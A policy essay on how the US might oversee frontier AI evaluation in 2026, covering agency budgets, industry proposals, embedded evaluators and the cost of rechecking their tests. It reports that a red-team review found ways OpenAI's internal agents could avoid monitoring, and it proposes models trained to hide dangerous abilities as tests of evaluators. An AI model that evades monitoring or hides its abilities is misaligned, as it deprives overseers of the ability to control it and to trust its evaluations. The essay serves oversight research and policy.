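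The Congressional Research Service reported that the bureau's budget rose to $235 million in 2026 and that the administration requested $450 million for 2027. The 2026 increase of $44 million almost matches the one CSIS had recommended, but it is unclear how much of it was spent on software. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), who heads the bureau, told a House committee that most of the 2027 increase would pay for enforcement, which would grow from 299 posts to 669. Kessler also wanted more engineers but did not mention new software. The bureau has not received the 2027 increase because the stopgap law keeps its budget at the 2026 level, Smith (2026) reported in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*.

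In April a House committee approved a bill to authorise $25 million a year for the bureau's IT from 2026 to 2029, the annual sum CSIS had proposed. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 4920, Bureau of Industry and Security Information Technology Modernization Act* (2026) notes that the spending would depend on later appropriations. A similar plan from Crow, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, would replace the bureau's main systems with a single one and would also depend on later appropriations. It is unclear whether either has become law.

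The existing systems make it hard for agencies to work together. GAO found that BIS handles licence applications on an unclassified system and sends them to other agencies through a classified one run by the Defense Department. Some supporting documents are on a third system that few people outside BIS can open. Officials at other agencies said they had sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to start a dispute, because they would then get to see all the information.

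In May 2026 Senator Banks was still complaining of BIS's "antiquated core technologies". *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) also says that BIS lacks access to reports from firms that take chips apart to see who made them. One of these firms discovered that the Chinese company Huawei was getting chip parts made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, through an intermediary, and told TSMC, which told BIS. But the bureau has at least one newer tool, a system that lets Kessler check and block any licence, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

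This history supports Ball's claim that an agency can go years without tools that a modest sum would buy, but it doesn't show that a private regulator is the answer. BIS's budget has more than doubled since 2017, but the money went to staff and new duties first. Congress could fix that by reserving money for software. The chip discovery shows that private firms may have better tools, but BIS could buy their reports. Britain gave AISI a large budget and time on supercomputers, so underfunding is not inevitable.

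### What developers proposed in 2026

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for the most advanced AI, modelled on FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds and the SEC supervises. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) explains that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and that the body would test them for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which the Treasury secretary was involved in developing. It is unclear whether that plan went further.

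Nguyen and Tabassi are former chief AI officials at the National Security Agency and NIST. They and Duffy think a body like FINRA could work, but they see several problems. Companies now grant access to their models at their own discretion, one release at a time. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for foreign spies. Some of its findings would be national security secrets, which FINRA has never had to handle.

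Nguyen and colleagues propose using AI companies' money to build shared testing tools, but not to set the standards. Independent institutions would run the tests. Each company would commit its money and its models together for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. A public regulator could use the tools too. But AI companies might take years to agree on who pays for them, given how long the stock exchanges quarreled over the Consolidated Audit Trail.

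Anthropic's proposal would give the government less control over evaluators than Ball's would. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides some state laws.

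Without licences, the government could not remove a careless evaluator as it could under Ball's plan. The court requirement would also make public testing more important, because officials would need strong evidence to convince a judge and the developer could respond with a favourable report from a private evaluator.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some private evaluators now work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

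In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, so Anthropic was too generous when it likened them to resident bank examiners, who work full-time at the banks they supervise. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, and a bank cannot choose them or delete parts of their findings.

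METR has nevertheless criticised both companies. Its *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported several ways OpenAI's internal agents could avoid monitoring. When the review began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It now monitors all of these runs for its most capable models.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR separately said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but readers of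 the public report cannot judge whether the redacted evidence supports the estimate.

### Whether evaluators go easy on developers

Nguyen and colleagues compare company-funded evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Better evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

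The researchers chose a group of factories at random, assigned their auditors by lot, and paid the auditors from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of the readings, and auditors later earned more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of the repeat readings.

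AI evaluators may not be as lenient as those auditors. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. But an evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to be lenient even if the company doesn't pay it.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., 2024) examines how nine auditing regimes, including those for nuclear safety and the life sciences, divide work between public bodies and private auditors. It concludes that the best division depends on how great the risk is, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. For advanced AI, it recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could run tests that only send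 questions to a model, and could examine a company's management and security.

Case studies cannot show which division of work prevents the most accidents, and a nuclear reactor changes far more slowly than an AI model. But the argument about secrecy applies to AI, because a private evaluator usually cannot use classified questions about weapons. American practice in 2026 is nearly the opposite of what Stein and colleagues recommend. Private evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and no similar arrangement for government staff appears to be public.

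They also thought that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public staff. IFP's plan for a fully equipped CAISI would pay for about 185 people, which is at the low end of that. The EU AI Office could manage with fewer because it hires contractors, while keeping the legal powers and the tests for itself.

### The least a supervisor would need

A regulator has to take an evaluator's word for a test result if it cannot repeat the test, but it doesn't need to repeat every test. Suppose private evaluators run the 120 sets of tests a year whose cost was estimated earlier for CAISI, where each set includes ten attempts at 100 tasks and uses 50 billion tokens.

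The regulator could pick 12 sets at random and repeat them in full. If 12 of the 120 reports were badly wrong, it would have a 74% chance of checking at least one of them. For the same 600 billion tokens, it could instead repeat one attempt at every task in all 120 sets. A sample of 100 attempts measures a model's success rate to within about 10 percentage points. The regulator would notice if an evaluator reported 20% for a model that succeeds 50% of the time, but probably not if it reported 45%.

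Checking a little of every set is the better way to catch serious errors. However, about six of the 120 results would look wrong by chance even if every evaluator were honest, so the regulator would have to repeat those six in full before accusing anyone. These repeats bring the total to 900 billion tokens a year.

Four servers like the ones NIST bought in August have 32 GPUs in total. At the speed reported for DeepSeek's models on older chips, those GPUs could process 900 billion tokens in about six months. If the models needed five times as much computing per token, the regulator would need nearly 80 such GPUs running all year. It could own the four servers and rent the remaining GPUs.

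| Minimum equipment and staff | Use | Rough yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four eight-GPU servers, kept for four years | Repeating tests on open-weight models | $0.8 million |
| Rented GPUs, equal to 45 running all year | Larger models and busy weeks | $1.2 million |
| An open test framework and the evaluators' full records | Rerunning tests and finding out why a model failed | Little, if licences require evaluators to supply them |
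| 20 staff at IFP's $350,000 each | Running the checks and questioning evaluators | $7 million |

Supervision would cost about $9 million a year in total. Private testing could therefore save a government most of IFP's $84 million, but the supervision would still cost nearly as much as CAISI's $10 million appropriation for 2026.

These figures cover only models that the regulator can run itself. Repeating 900 billion tokens' worth of tests on closed models would cost another $9 million, at $10 per million tokens. The law would have to require developers to supply those tokens free and at a reasonable speed. Otherwise the regulator could afford to check only a small part of the results.

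Repeating a test shows whether the evaluator ran it honestly, but if the test misses a danger, the regulator will miss it too. The regulator should therefore also test the evaluators. American medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose contents the people testing them already know. A regulator could similarly train an open-weight model to hide a dangerous ability, then see which evaluators find it. Fully retraining a model with 120 billion weights takes about 1.9 terabytes of memory, which would nearly fill one of the four servers, so the regulator would probably use two.

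The regulator could not repeat an assessment like METR's at Anthropic in this way, because that assessment relied on the company's internal data. To check it, the regulator would need the legal right to see the evidence Anthropic redacted.
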